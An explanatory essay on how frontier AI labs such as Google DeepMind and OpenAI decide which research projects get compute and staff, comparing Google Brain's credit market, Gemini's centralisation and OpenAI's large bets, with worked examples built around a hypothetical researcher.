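# How AI research labs choose their projects: company roadmaps and researchers' own interests

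## What a lab decides when it chooses a research project

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, trains AI models at or near the best current performance. Its researchers have more ideas than the lab can try at full size. The scarcest input is usually compute, or computing power, which labs measure in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The lab therefore has to decide which ideas get chips and staff, and which get a place in the next large model. A lab's research portfolio is all the projects it supports at one time, with the share of resources each one gets.

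A lab can choose its projects in two ways. In top-down (or roadmap-driven) choice, leaders set the goals and assign people and compute to them. The roadmap is the plan that states these goals, usually with dates, and leaders expect projects to contribute to it. In bottom-up (or researcher-driven) choice, individuals or small groups start projects they judge promising, and the lab supports them if they produce results. Most labs mix the two. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in the interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that his company does both. He said that respected managers set the direction, and that researchers with "cold hard evidence" have put things on the roadmap that no leader was pushing.

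Calling a whole lab bottom-up or top-down is rarely accurate, because a project can start bottom-up and become top-down within a few months. Following a single idea makes this change easier to see.

### One idea on its way through a lab

Suppose Lena, a researcher at a lab, suspects that models would handle long documents better if training started with short texts and gradually moved to long ones.

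In some labs, researchers can start a project without permission. *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay by an engineer who joined the company in May 2024 and left about a year later, describes small groups who began projects without asking anyone. When he arrived, the company had no research roadmap for the next quarter. Three or four rival prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, existed before the company decided to push for a launch. At this stage, Lena needs nobody else's approval. But according to the engineer, researchers probably won't work on a problem they consider boring or already solved. Topics can also come from a lab's leaders. In the 2025 interview *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said their research was aiming at an automated researcher, a system that discovers new ideas by itself. A proposal that clearly serves a goal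 like that presumably faces fewer obstacles later.

Lena picked this idea over a dozen others using her research taste, the skill of judging in advance which ideas will succeed and matter. Chen has been somewhat inconsistent about how important taste is. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* he called it "a little bit overrated" and advised newcomers to acquire it by replicating admired papers down to the exact training curves. About 15 minutes later, he said it was one of the things that set researchers apart from engineers. In their joint interview, he and Pachocki described taste more specifically as picking a problem of the right difficulty, knowing when to persist and when to switch, and being honest about whether the idea is working.

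The next step is an exploratory experiment, a small test of an idea before anyone tries it at scale. Lena trains two small models, one on texts in the usual order and one on texts in her order, and compares them. If she has an allowance of chips, she can approve this herself; otherwise her manager decides. The comparison is difficult because very small models fail hard questions almost uniformly, however they were trained. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model, therefore uses one suite of tests for early decisions with small compute budgets (models under 1 billion parameters, for instance) and another for decisions about the final run. It also holds back four benchmarks entirely, to avoid tuning the model to its own tests. Lena runs the same risk, because if she tries enough orderings, one of them will look good by luck.

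Once Lena has a promising result, she asks for two engineers and a test a hundred times larger. The decision is no longer hers. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen described how he and Pachocki rank a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months, for a research staff of 500. He said the hardest decisions concern projects the company cannot fund for now. By June 2026 he was describing a more directive system, in which three to five bets in each research organisation get large blocks of compute and managers can allocate flexible pools to whatever they believe in. At a lab like that, Lena can try a research head who could rank her project highly or a manager with spare compute. Colleagues may be easier to get than compute. According to *Reflections on OpenAI*, when the Codex team needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT, two of them arrived the next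 day.

Labs refuse some projects because of decisions executives made years earlier. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast that the company's cloud business gives up short-term revenue so that its AI researchers have enough compute, as Mint reported in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says company is giving up short-term cloud revenue*. He added that today's supply reflects decisions he made in 2024. Executives who had never heard of Lena's idea may have decided how many chips she can compete for.

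If the bigger test succeeds, she wants her method in the large training run, the costly training of a flagship model that incorporates successful ideas. She has to convince whoever leads the run that the ordering will help alongside everyone else's changes, at a size nobody has tried. Whether it helps by itself no longer matters much. The leader also has good reason to distrust a clean result. Chen and Pachocki recalled software bugs that went unnoticed for months and invalidated experiments.

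Labs do not publish their rules for this promotion, but an automated system offers a rough parallel. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes software that searches for new model designs and moves them up in stages. A candidate must improve on at least two of its four peers. In one version of the system, it must then pass two intermediate tests before it is trained on the full target. That version hides the full-target results from the component that proposes new candidates, so that a few early successes do not pull every search towards similar designs. A human lab can hardly copy this precaution, because its researchers hear whose ideas were chosen.

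Finally, Lena would like to publish. Research heads and executives can approve this, but they may refuse because a paper would show rivals the method. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer wrote that he could not tell outsiders in any detail what he was working on and that most of the company's safety work was never made public. The lab may also cancel Lena's line of work, possibly for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In an interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Alex Kantrowitz described the company as shutting down video generation to concentrate on a single app for business and coding (transcript on Versolexis). Labs can also withhold or cancel whole models. Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, relayed an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house, or whether to train new ones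 at all.

### Four decisions that are easy to confuse

Lena's story contains four decisions: who proposes a project, who selects it as worth doing, who allocates people and compute to it, and who can stop it. Discussions of "research freedom" often treat these as one decision. OpenAI made similar distinctions in a September 2026 statement about AI agents in its own research. The company reserved three decisions for people: what its priorities are, which ideas and results to pursue, and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Agents do a growing share of the work between those decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. If that trend continues, more candidate projects will compete for the same few large runs, and selection and allocation will matter more.

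In practice, one of these decisions is quite often made without the others. Leaders can select a project and then fail to resource it. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its compute to a safety team but, according to Fortune (2024), failed to provide it. A researcher can also propose something and give up before anyone has refused. A 2026 article by Julia Love of Bloomberg, carried by Advisor Perspectives, describes how Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google, photographed a board game and asked the company's Gemini model who was winning. He found that neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell. After discussing the problem with colleagues, he concluded that he would never get the compute to work on it and left to found a company. On this account, no leader turned him down, so a tally of rejected proposals would miss his case and probably many others.

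Stopping a project is another separate decision. Dai told Love that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Google needed the chips elsewhere, so it could pause the projects without anyone judging them bad.

Even allocation may be under more than one person's control. Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the company's formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important, according to unnamed sources in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Control can also shift toward project leads, because they have more information. At fifteen minutes per project, reviewing 300 projects would take 75 hours, so Chen and Pachocki must rely heavily on what the leads tell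 them. Economists would say that the two men have formal authority, the right to decide, but that the people who know the work keep some of the real authority, the actual control over the decision.

So a lab may well let ideas arise freely while its leaders control the chips. But that control still affects what researchers propose, because they can see where the chips go, even if nobody orders them to change topic. Dai said that people at Google who want more compute often turn to short-term questions whose answers might fit into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, described a carrot (compute, promotion, a share in the glory of the big run) and a stick (no chips otherwise).

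### Why AI differs from most sciences

In frontier AI, a full-scale experiment is far larger than the first test of an idea. In many other fields, a group with its own grant can take an idea from hunch to finished result. A chemist who wants to try an unusual catalyst needs a bench, some reagents and a student, and the full-scale experiment is often the same size as the first test.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Say that each of Lena's first test models has 1 billion parameters and reads 20 billion tokens. One test then takes

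6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

A flagship with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 200,000 times as many as one small test. The sizes are invented, but they show why a lab can approve small tests freely: two hundred of them would use a thousandth of the flagship's compute. Small tests do still add up. Chen said in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* that OpenAI spends more compute on exploration than on training the final model, and thought most people would find this surprising.

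Small tests are useful only if they predict something about large runs. Part of the reason to think they do is that training follows scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the resources used in training and the resulting performance. Chen says these laws have held over almost ten orders of magnitude. However, they describe models in general and don't guarantee that a particular trick will work at a larger scale. Lena's ordering might help a small model and do nothing for a large one, so labs also run tests at sizes in between.

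A large training run produces a single model, so researchers can't share it the way astronomers share a telescope, taking turns and each leaving with their own data. Lena can't test her ordering in one tenth of the model while a colleague tests something else in another tenth, because every change acts on the same parameters. If the finished model turns out worse than expected, it may be very hard to tell whose change was responsible, and credit for a success is just as hard to divide. Somebody therefore has to decide for all the teams what goes in. This gives even a lab that prizes independence a strong reason to make that final decision from the top down, but much less reason to choose researchers' initial projects that way.

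### What the evidence can show

Most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from current and former lab employees, who can describe mechanisms that no public record contains, such as the spreadsheet of 300 projects. Their view is partial, as the better witnesses admit. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes itself as a "little window" into a big place. Those who talk most freely have usually left. Love's main named sources on Google now work at start-ups, several of which they founded. A start-up that is recruiting researchers benefits if the big lab looks slow and stingy. Google told Love that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities.

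Serving executives have the opposite incentive. Chen said that OpenAI is not in the business of catching up with other labs on benchmarks, in an interview that opened with Meta's attempts to hire his staff. His remark that people try to make backroom deals for chips deserves more weight, because it reflects poorly on his own system. An honest account of OpenAI from 2024 may also be wrong about the company in 2026.

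Publications are easier to count and check, but they omit secret work. If Lena's lab keeps her method to itself, no paper will record it, and a failed version would probably leave no public trace either. A fall in a lab's paper count might mean that its researchers are exploring less, or only that they are publishing less. Spending records can show how much compute went to research, but not who chose the projects.

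Formal models don't depend on the missing records because they start from assumptions, and their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. In a model where the researcher knows much more than the leader about an idea's prospects, letting the researcher choose tends to work better. If researchers in the model also prefer interesting problems to useful ones, that advantage shrinks or disappears.

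Experiments could in principle settle more, but most have been done in other sciences, where a scientist who gets more freedom can often finish the project. At a frontier lab, the same freedom would cover Lena's proposal and her small test, but the leader of the large run would still decide whether to use the result. Findings from other sciences therefore probably apply better to those early steps than to the later ones.

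## Google: from a market in computing credits to one main model

Until 2023, researchers in Google's Brain team chose their own projects and had roughly equal claims on the chips. Since then, Google has built its AI research around one model, Gemini, and leaders make most of the allocation decisions. Much else changed in those years, especially the size of a serious experiment, so comparing the two periods can't isolate the effect of the new rules, but it does show what each arrangement made easy or hard.

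### How the credit market worked

Google Brain gave each researcher credits for chip time. Two former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, described an internal market in which the price of chips moved with demand, in Julia Love's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (Bloomberg, 2026, carried by Advisor Perspectives). Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) at Google in 2017, called the system a "UBI kind of chip allocation", referring to universal basic income, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. He said that basically everyone had one credit and people could pool them.

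Suppose 40 researchers each get one credit, and the price of chips changes with demand. If they all spend their credits in the same week, each credit buys a fortieth of the chips. If 20 of them are on holiday and spend nothing, each credit spent buys a twentieth. Researchers who can wait for a quiet week therefore get more chips for their credit. A researcher who wants half the chips in a busy week needs 20 credits, her own and 19 from colleagues.

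Goldie said that teams pooled their credits, and that people used their teammates' credits while those teammates were asleep or on holiday. She remembered this fondly as a way to "bond together and make something happen".

Under these rules Lena, the researcher with the idea about the order of training texts, could have tested it without convincing anyone senior, because her credit would have bought the same number of chips whether or not her managers liked the idea. She could also have dropped it with little loss. Shazeer thought Brain was good at getting people to say when their work was failing and try something else. The equal allowance presumably helped, because nobody lost chips by saying so.

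But the system depended on experiments being small. Former employees told Love that until fairly recently, a researcher could run a meaningful project with little compute. Shazeer estimated that a top lab now has about a million times the compute used to train the Transformer. Once the most interesting experiments needed a large part of all the chips, one person's share was no longer enough.

### Nineteen or twenty colleagues

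David Luan blames the credit market for Google's failure to build GPT-3 before OpenAI, which released the large language model in 2020. Luan led engineering at OpenAI, then spent a year at Google leading its work on large language models and co-leading Brain. In a Latent Space podcast interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he said anyone who wanted to run a giant computing job had to convince "like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work".

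Luan had expected Google to win because it had the chips and the inventors of the Transformer, and Shazeer was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. He thought Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs (tensor processing units, the AI chips Google designs itself), and that OpenAI would then have lost. He described a research leader as partly a "portfolio allocator", who gathers people around a few good ideas, moves resources to whatever is working and disbands what isn't. He said nobody at Google did this while he was there.

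Unanimous agreement is hard to get even from friendly colleagues. Suppose a job needs 19 particular people to give up their credits, and each agrees with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is

0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135,

or about 13.5%.

A buyer would do better in a market with more possible sellers, because no particular person has to sell. If the buyer needs any 19 of 22 colleagues, the chance that enough will sell rises to about 83%, and with 25 colleagues it is about 99%. Brain had many more researchers than that, so Luan's number doesn't by itself explain why nobody could put together a giant job.

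What a seller got in return may matter more. If credits could be used only for chips, a colleague who handed one over gave up some of her own research for, at best, a share in someone else's. Colleagues were also unlikely to decide independently whether to sell. Brain's researchers presumably read many of the same papers, and if most doubted that bigger models were worth the chips, most would have refused, however many possible sellers there were. Luan says that most labs had not yet understood how much scale mattered. In a market where everyone holds an equal share of the credits, an idea's share of the chips roughly matches its share of supporters, whereas a leader who believes in the idea can give it half the chips even if almost nobody else believes in it.

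### How far the market explains GPT-3

Luan worked at OpenAI during the race and saw Google from the inside only afterwards. He says OpenAI won because it "took big swings" and focused, which is flattering to his former employer. Blaming Google's rules is also convenient for him as a former co-lead of Brain.

Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had no such reason to praise OpenAI. When an interviewer put Luan's account to him in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* in February 2026, he said he would "somewhat agree". But he also described a wider problem, which a better market inside Brain would not have fixed. Brain, other parts of Google Research, and Google's London lab, DeepMind, all had their own projects on language models or on multimodal models, which handle images and other material as well as text. This split up the chips and the best people.

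DeepMind doesn't fit Luan's explanation well. It shared a parent company with Google and had a more top-down structure, yet it didn't build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI either. Its leaders may have underrated scale, preferred other goals or lacked the chips. If they underrated scale, giving Google's leaders more control over how computing was allocated would have helped only if those leaders had judged scale better.

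Dean also gave Patel a different reason for Google's lateness. He said many employees enjoyed chatting with Google's internal chatbot, Meena, over lunch during the pandemic. Such models often got facts wrong and could produce offensive replies, and people who worked on search wanted the right answer almost every time. Dean said Google hadn't quite appreciated how useful a chatbot would be for requests that nobody makes to a search engine, such as help with a note to a vet.

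These worries explain why Google was slow to release a model better than they explain why it failed to train a large enough one. Google may well have been slow at both, for different reasons. Meena also shows that the credit market did not prevent all language-model research.

The market probably made a training run the size of GPT-3's harder to organise. Luan's stronger claim, that Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half its TPUs, is impossible to check. Luan presents Shazeer as the person the market held back, but Shazeer praised the market when he spoke to Patel. He was co-leading Gemini at the time, though, and may not have wanted to reopen an old dispute in public.

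### The merger and the start of Gemini

Love contrasted DeepMind's "more top-down structure" with Brain, where researchers pursued passion projects with little supervision. There is less public evidence about how DeepMind chose its projects than about how Brain did. Ioannis Antonoglou, a former DeepMind researcher, told Love that he had ample compute while working on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and ran the lab, made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective, according to three people interviewed by Reuters and cited in The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. In 2024 he shared one with John Jumper, a co-inventor of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. These accounts fit a lab whose leaders pick a few large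 goals and give them ample resources, but they don't show who first proposed AlphaGo or AlphaFold. A researcher may have persuaded the leaders to pursue either one.

Dean says Gemini began with a one-page memo in which he told colleagues they were "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". He proposed combining the separate efforts and training a single model that would be multimodal from the start and good at everything. He also chose the name, which is Latin for "twins" and suited two labs coming together. NASA's Gemini programme was also a step towards Apollo.

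Dean told Latent Space that the memo worked, but Google also had other reasons to act. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Fortune). In 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind to catch up. The memo gave executives a plan, but without ChatGPT they might not have been willing to make two labs give up their own models.

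Shazeer told Patel that allocation for Gemini had been "mostly top-down". He said this led people to collaborate more and made it rarer for five groups to build the same thing. But a lead now heard from hundreds of groups, he added, each reporting that its work was going well and deserved more chips. A Gemini researcher who admits failure may lose chips to a colleague who exaggerates, whereas at Brain she would have kept her computing credits, and the lead can't easily tell which of them is right. Shazeer expected Google to move to a mix of top-down and bottom-up allocation.

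Dean described a gentler way for leaders to influence projects. He kept an internal slide deck called "Go, Jeff, Wacky Ideas", with suggestions for what people might build. Sometimes a suggestion excited someone enough to start working on it with him.

A single main model also requires some decisions to be made centrally. Dean told Latent Space that Google would love to train Gemini on data from 200 more languages, but that this would displace other data and make the model worse at, for example, programming in Perl. A team that cares about those languages can't just add the data on its own, because that would make the model worse for other teams.

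Dean would like to loosen this constraint by changing the models. In the interview with Patel, he imagined a small group training a separate module for Southeast Asian languages and attaching it to a larger model. A hundred teams around Google could then improve different parts at once. He said this would be a "pretty different way of operating" from how Google develops Gemini, and that the company would need evidence that it was the right way.

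### Competing for chips under Gemini

Brain's arrangement partly survives. Dai told Love, in the article that Advisor Perspectives carried, that Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but that chips are short whenever the company is training a large model. The 2024 training run stopped some projects for about three months. A researcher whose question will take two years to answer has to expect another such interruption before she finishes. A short project on the next Gemini is less likely to be interrupted, and Dai said it is also easier to justify to leadership. Both pressures push researchers towards short-term work, even if no manager forbids longer projects.

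Researchers also compete with the rest of the company for chips. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," said Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, in Love's article. The three are the AI lab, the search business and the cloud business, which rents the chips to outside customers. According to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*, the cloud business grew by 82% in a quarter, and its customers include Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini. The Decoder's *DeepMind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a source who told CNBC that Google allocates capacity years in advance but that priorities can shift with little notice. Even engineers trying to use Google's own AI coding tools often hit capacity limits, a former employee said in Bloomberg's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026).

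Some researchers have responded by leaving. Dai's start-up, Elorian, works on visual reasoning, the weakness he had noticed in Gemini. He left partly to be sure of having compute. He told Love that a start-up that pays for a year of compute is sure to get it, and "no one's going to take it away".

Goldie left DeepMind with a colleague, Azalia Mirhoseini, to found Ricursive Intelligence, which launched in late 2025. Google offered her more compute if she stayed, so at least some of the shortage came from Google's priorities, and a researcher it was afraid to lose could get more. Ricursive has raised $335 million, yet Goldie said its compute is about equal to what Google had offered her. But she now controls that compute and no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

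Antonoglou, who was helping to build Gemini, thought Google gave too little compute to its post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from large amounts of general data. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, believed that the next advances would come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. They weren't sure Google would pursue this, and in 2024 they left to found Reflection AI. Google had by then agreed on one main model, but its researchers still disagreed about which stages of training should get the chips.

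These founders still had to persuade investors and suppliers to fund their compute, which is easier for people who have worked at a famous lab and have a plan that might make money. Researchers who couldn't raise money are probably still at Google or have dropped their ideas, and reporters are less likely to hear from them. Three successful departures therefore can't show how often Google turns down good projects.

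Google replied to Love that its allocation process balances the needs of customers and users against long-term investment in research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that leaders focus on giving DeepMind the resources to build cutting-edge models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". This is largely consistent with the researchers' accounts, since Pichai is defending the priority on frontier models that people like Dai and Goldie found so hard to work around.

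### The changes of 2026

For a time, concentrating on Gemini seemed to work. Nolan wrote that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals and led OpenAI to declare its own code red in late 2025. Then Google fell behind again. In May 2026 it promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it missed that date and another in July. In early August Google had still not released the model, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was testing it.

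Three DeepMind engineers, who spoke to Nolan anonymously, blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding. One said that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals moved ahead on coding and on agents, systems that carry out longer tasks by themselves. By the time a company notices such a problem, the engineer said, months have passed and it "becomes political". Google accepted that it needed to improve in coding and said its teams were working on it.

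If the engineers are right, this is the main danger of top-down choice. When leaders misjudge what will matter next year, most of the lab's work suffers, and a researcher who suspects the mistake may not have enough chips to prove it. But Google also built Gemini 3 under mostly top-down allocation, so the structure can't fully explain what went wrong afterwards. And Brain's researchers, with a computing credit each, might not have chosen coding any sooner.

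On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Hassabis had been handing him responsibility for Gemini for about a year, according to Albergotti's (2026) Semafor report, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*.

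The engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence from Google. A spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Another source in the Reuters report carried by The Indian Express expected the appointment to make Gemini more product-oriented. If that happens, researchers on long-term projects may find it even harder to get chips. One engineer said that when something at Google does badly, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation, with "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

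Dean's departure became public on the same day, though a Google spokesperson said the moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Shazeer had already left for OpenAI in June. Dean and three senior colleagues are founding Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments. Dean will now choose projects outside Google's allocation system, as Dai and Goldie do, but unlike them he has Google as a founding investor and cloud partner, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

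## OpenAI: a few large bets and many small projects

Google gave its researchers equal claims on its chips for years and then centralised. OpenAI's leaders began making large bets much earlier, while researchers kept a lot of freedom to start small projects. OpenAI still does both, but insiders disagree about how far a small project can now get without backing from the company's leaders.

### From papers to giant swings

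David Luan joined when OpenAI had about 30 employees. He told Latent Space that on his second or third day, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever asked him to take over managing their staff so that they could return to hands-on technical work. Luan's job was to turn several early projects into coherent teams. One project, already well under way, was a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2.

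Luan thinks AI research changed around 2017. For about five years before that, a researcher and three friends could write a paper that changed the field. Most labs missed the change, he said, but OpenAI noticed it, largely because Sutskever kept telling colleagues that data centres would cover the world. OpenAI also needed to offer recruits more than a smaller version of Google Brain with a shorter commute for people who lived in San Francisco.

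Luan's answer was to organise the lab around "giant swings and bets". Leaders would pick a big scientific result they wanted to show and do whatever it took to solve the problem, whether or not the method was new. A team that has to win at Dota can use an old method with more computers, without needing the new method that a publication requires. Leaders would still leave some room for bottom-up research.

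Dota and the GPT language models both became large bets, but GPT started much smaller. According to the Latent Space conversation, OpenAI's work on it began with Alec Radford, a researcher who was obsessed with Transformers and tried using them to analyze the sentiment of Reddit posts. The Dota project relied on reinforcement learning from scratch, which Luan now calls "a pretty terrible way" to reach general intelligence quickly. Language models instead learn from what people have already written, so they don't have to rediscover it.

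The Dota work may still have been useful. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who run OpenAI's research, recalled that the company had struggled for years to find a good environment for reinforcement learning. Language models eventually provided one. The company also spent years teaching a robot to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025) that some of the robotics project's ideas were later used in language models.

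Luan thought Google lacked the portfolio allocator he had tried to be at OpenAI, a leader who keeps moving resources towards whatever works. His job, he said, was never to promote "a million ideas" that lacked critical mass. Suppose such a leader has 16 ideas and 64 units of compute. Equal shares would give each idea 4 units. The leader could instead proceed in rounds:

- all 16 ideas get 1 unit each;
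- the best 8 get 2 more units each;
- the best 4 get 4 more each;
- the best 2 get 8 more each.

Each round uses 16 units, so the total is still 64. But the two finalists have received 15 units each, nearly four times an equal share.

This works only if the early rounds keep the right ideas. Suppose the usual training method makes 100 errors on a small test, and every tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the remaining errors. A new method makes 130 errors, but each tenfold increase removes 20% of those remaining. After three such increases, the usual method makes about 73 errors and the new one about 67, so a leader who ranked the two by the small test would have dropped the better method.

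### A long-term plan without a quarterly one

McGrew said that OpenAI's roadmap was already "fairly obvious internally" in 2020, when he, Sutskever, Radford and Dario Amodei (now head of Anthropic) looked at the newly trained GPT-3. They wanted to scale it up to GPT-4, add images and other kinds of data until a model could operate a computer, and give models more time to think before answering. They also immediately started training GPT-3 to write code.

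Yet Calvin French-Owen, the engineer who wrote *Reflections on OpenAI*, found no plan for the next quarter when he arrived in 2024, though one existed by the time he left. McGrew was probably talking about long-term goals and French-Owen about short-term plans. A lab can know for years that it wants models to use computers without knowing who will work on what next quarter. Chen made the same distinction in *OpenAI's Research Playbook*. He wants the high-level roadmap to stay stable because people need something to ground themselves in, while the order of the work, the resources and the individual projects change.

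Researchers had a lot of freedom within that long-term plan. The head of the Codex team used to tell French-Owen to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". A manager who wanted something done had to "nerd-snipe" a researcher, which means presenting a problem too enticing to leave alone. This is hard to do with a dull problem, even if the answer would be useful. Teams also duplicated each other's work. French-Owen saw about half a dozen software libraries for things like managing queues, and he started out on an internal project similar to one that another team was building.

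Codex began with a company-level goal, which OpenAI set in November 2024, of launching a coding agent in 2025. By February, small groups working without a detailed plan had built several rival internal tools. Two teams then merged, and about 17 people built the product in seven weeks.

French-Owen was a product engineer on a project the company wanted, so he may not have seen how researchers with less popular ideas got GPUs, the chips that run OpenAI's models. His team borrowed two engineers overnight, but lending engineers costs little compared with GPUs. He wrote that almost everything at OpenAI is a rounding error next to the cost of GPUs.

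OpenAI's management described the company in much the same way. Fidji Simo joined in August 2025 to run its products and found no typical product roadmap. That December, she wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10*, an essay for the company's tenth birthday, that "Direction comes from the bottom up". She explained that researchers follow their interests, and when results look promising, small groups work out the technical details and the collaboration grows from there.

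Simo pointed out that many breakthroughs across the field began as passion projects of one or two people, including the GPT series and the discovery of scaling laws. These examples are all successes, and nobody knows how many passion projects failed or how many good ones stopped for lack of computing power. Simo didn't explain who decides whether a result is promising enough for the project to grow.

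### Asking for chips

Two months later, ten current and former employees gave the Financial Times a bleaker account, which The Irish Times published as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. They said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, whereas Google Brain had given its researchers equal credits.

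According to several people close to OpenAI, executives had recently often refused resources to researchers who didn't work on language models, or given them too little to validate their ideas. Too little can be nearly as bad as nothing, because someone with the new method in the example above could run the small test, where it loses with 130 errors to 100, but not the larger tests where it wins.

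The teams behind OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and its image generator, DALL-E, felt neglected. A former senior employee said that there was "some willingness" in theory to do other kinds of research, but that getting resources for it was so hard that "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". Another person said that work outside the central teams had become "increasingly political". French-Owen, however, had written that political manoeuvring mattered less at OpenAI than it might elsewhere. Perhaps the company changed after he left in mid-2025, or perhaps Codex was central enough that he rarely needed to manoeuvre.

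In December 2025, after the release of Gemini 3, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and made improving ChatGPT the priority. Anthropic's Claude was also getting better at writing code. The code red probably made it harder to get chips for other projects, but the shift had already begun. One person told the Financial Times that OpenAI had been winding down projects unrelated to language models over the past year. The company also had to show investors enough revenue to justify its $500 billion valuation.

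Chen rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute and investment, and that the company had "hundreds of bottom-up projects exploring long-horizon questions beyond any single product".

Chen and his critics could both be right. In June 2026 he described three main areas of research: pre-training (which gives a model its general knowledge), reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training. If each is an organisation with three to five large bets, OpenAI has between 9 and 15. Suppose it has 300 projects, and 15 large bets use 80% of the research compute. Each bet then gets about 5.3% of the compute, roughly 76 times the 0.07% that each of the other 285 projects gets. The 80% is invented, but a lab that divided its compute this way would have hundreds of bottom-up projects and would still refuse most researchers who asked for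 enough chips to prove a large idea.

They may also mean different things by "foundational". Chen presumably counts work on a better general language model, which a researcher on video might see as work on ChatGPT. The categories are hard to separate even in a friendly account. Chiang, summarising an April 2026 interview with Pachocki in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, writes that OpenAI sets aside a very large share of its compute for the most scalable research on general intelligence, and that this compute "stays reserved for the core product line". One model can serve both purposes, so the share that goes to foundational research is weak evidence of how varied the research is.

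Neither Chen nor the employees said how many projects outside language models asked for more chips after a good first result, or how many got them. Those numbers would be more useful. The employees may also be a skewed sample, since people who got the compute they wanted had less reason to complain to a reporter.

### A dispute over continual learning

Jerry Tworek was a vice-president of research at OpenAI and had led its work on reasoning, in which models learn to work through a problem before answering. He left in January 2026, after seven years, to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI".

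Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing earlier knowledge. According to people close to him, he asked for more compute and staff, and leadership refused. The argument ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture, built around large language models, was more promising.

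In the interview that Chiang summarised, Pachocki called continual learning "the thing that we're building". He traced it back to GPT-3's in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, which he expected to keep improving. So the two men seem to have shared a goal but disagreed about whether today's kind of model could reach it.

Ideally, experiments would settle such a question, but one side controlled the compute that the other needed. This is hard to avoid, because anyone who knows enough to judge a research proposal probably already has strong views about it. A neutral executive could allocate the chips, but might not know which side was right.

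Pachocki had once backed an unpopular project himself. Chen said that when OpenAI began working seriously on reasoning, people inside the company asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credited Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to continue, and said it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea. McGrew said this work began in 2021, about three years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Leaders protected the project because they believed in it, but Tworek apparently had no such backer for continual learning.

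OpenAI's work on reasoning turned out very well, which is some reason to trust Pachocki's judgement on what to pursue next. But Tworek had led much of that work, so his record was also good. There is no public evidence of how promising his early results on continual learning were, if he had any, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI turned down its next big advance or avoided wasting a lot of chips.

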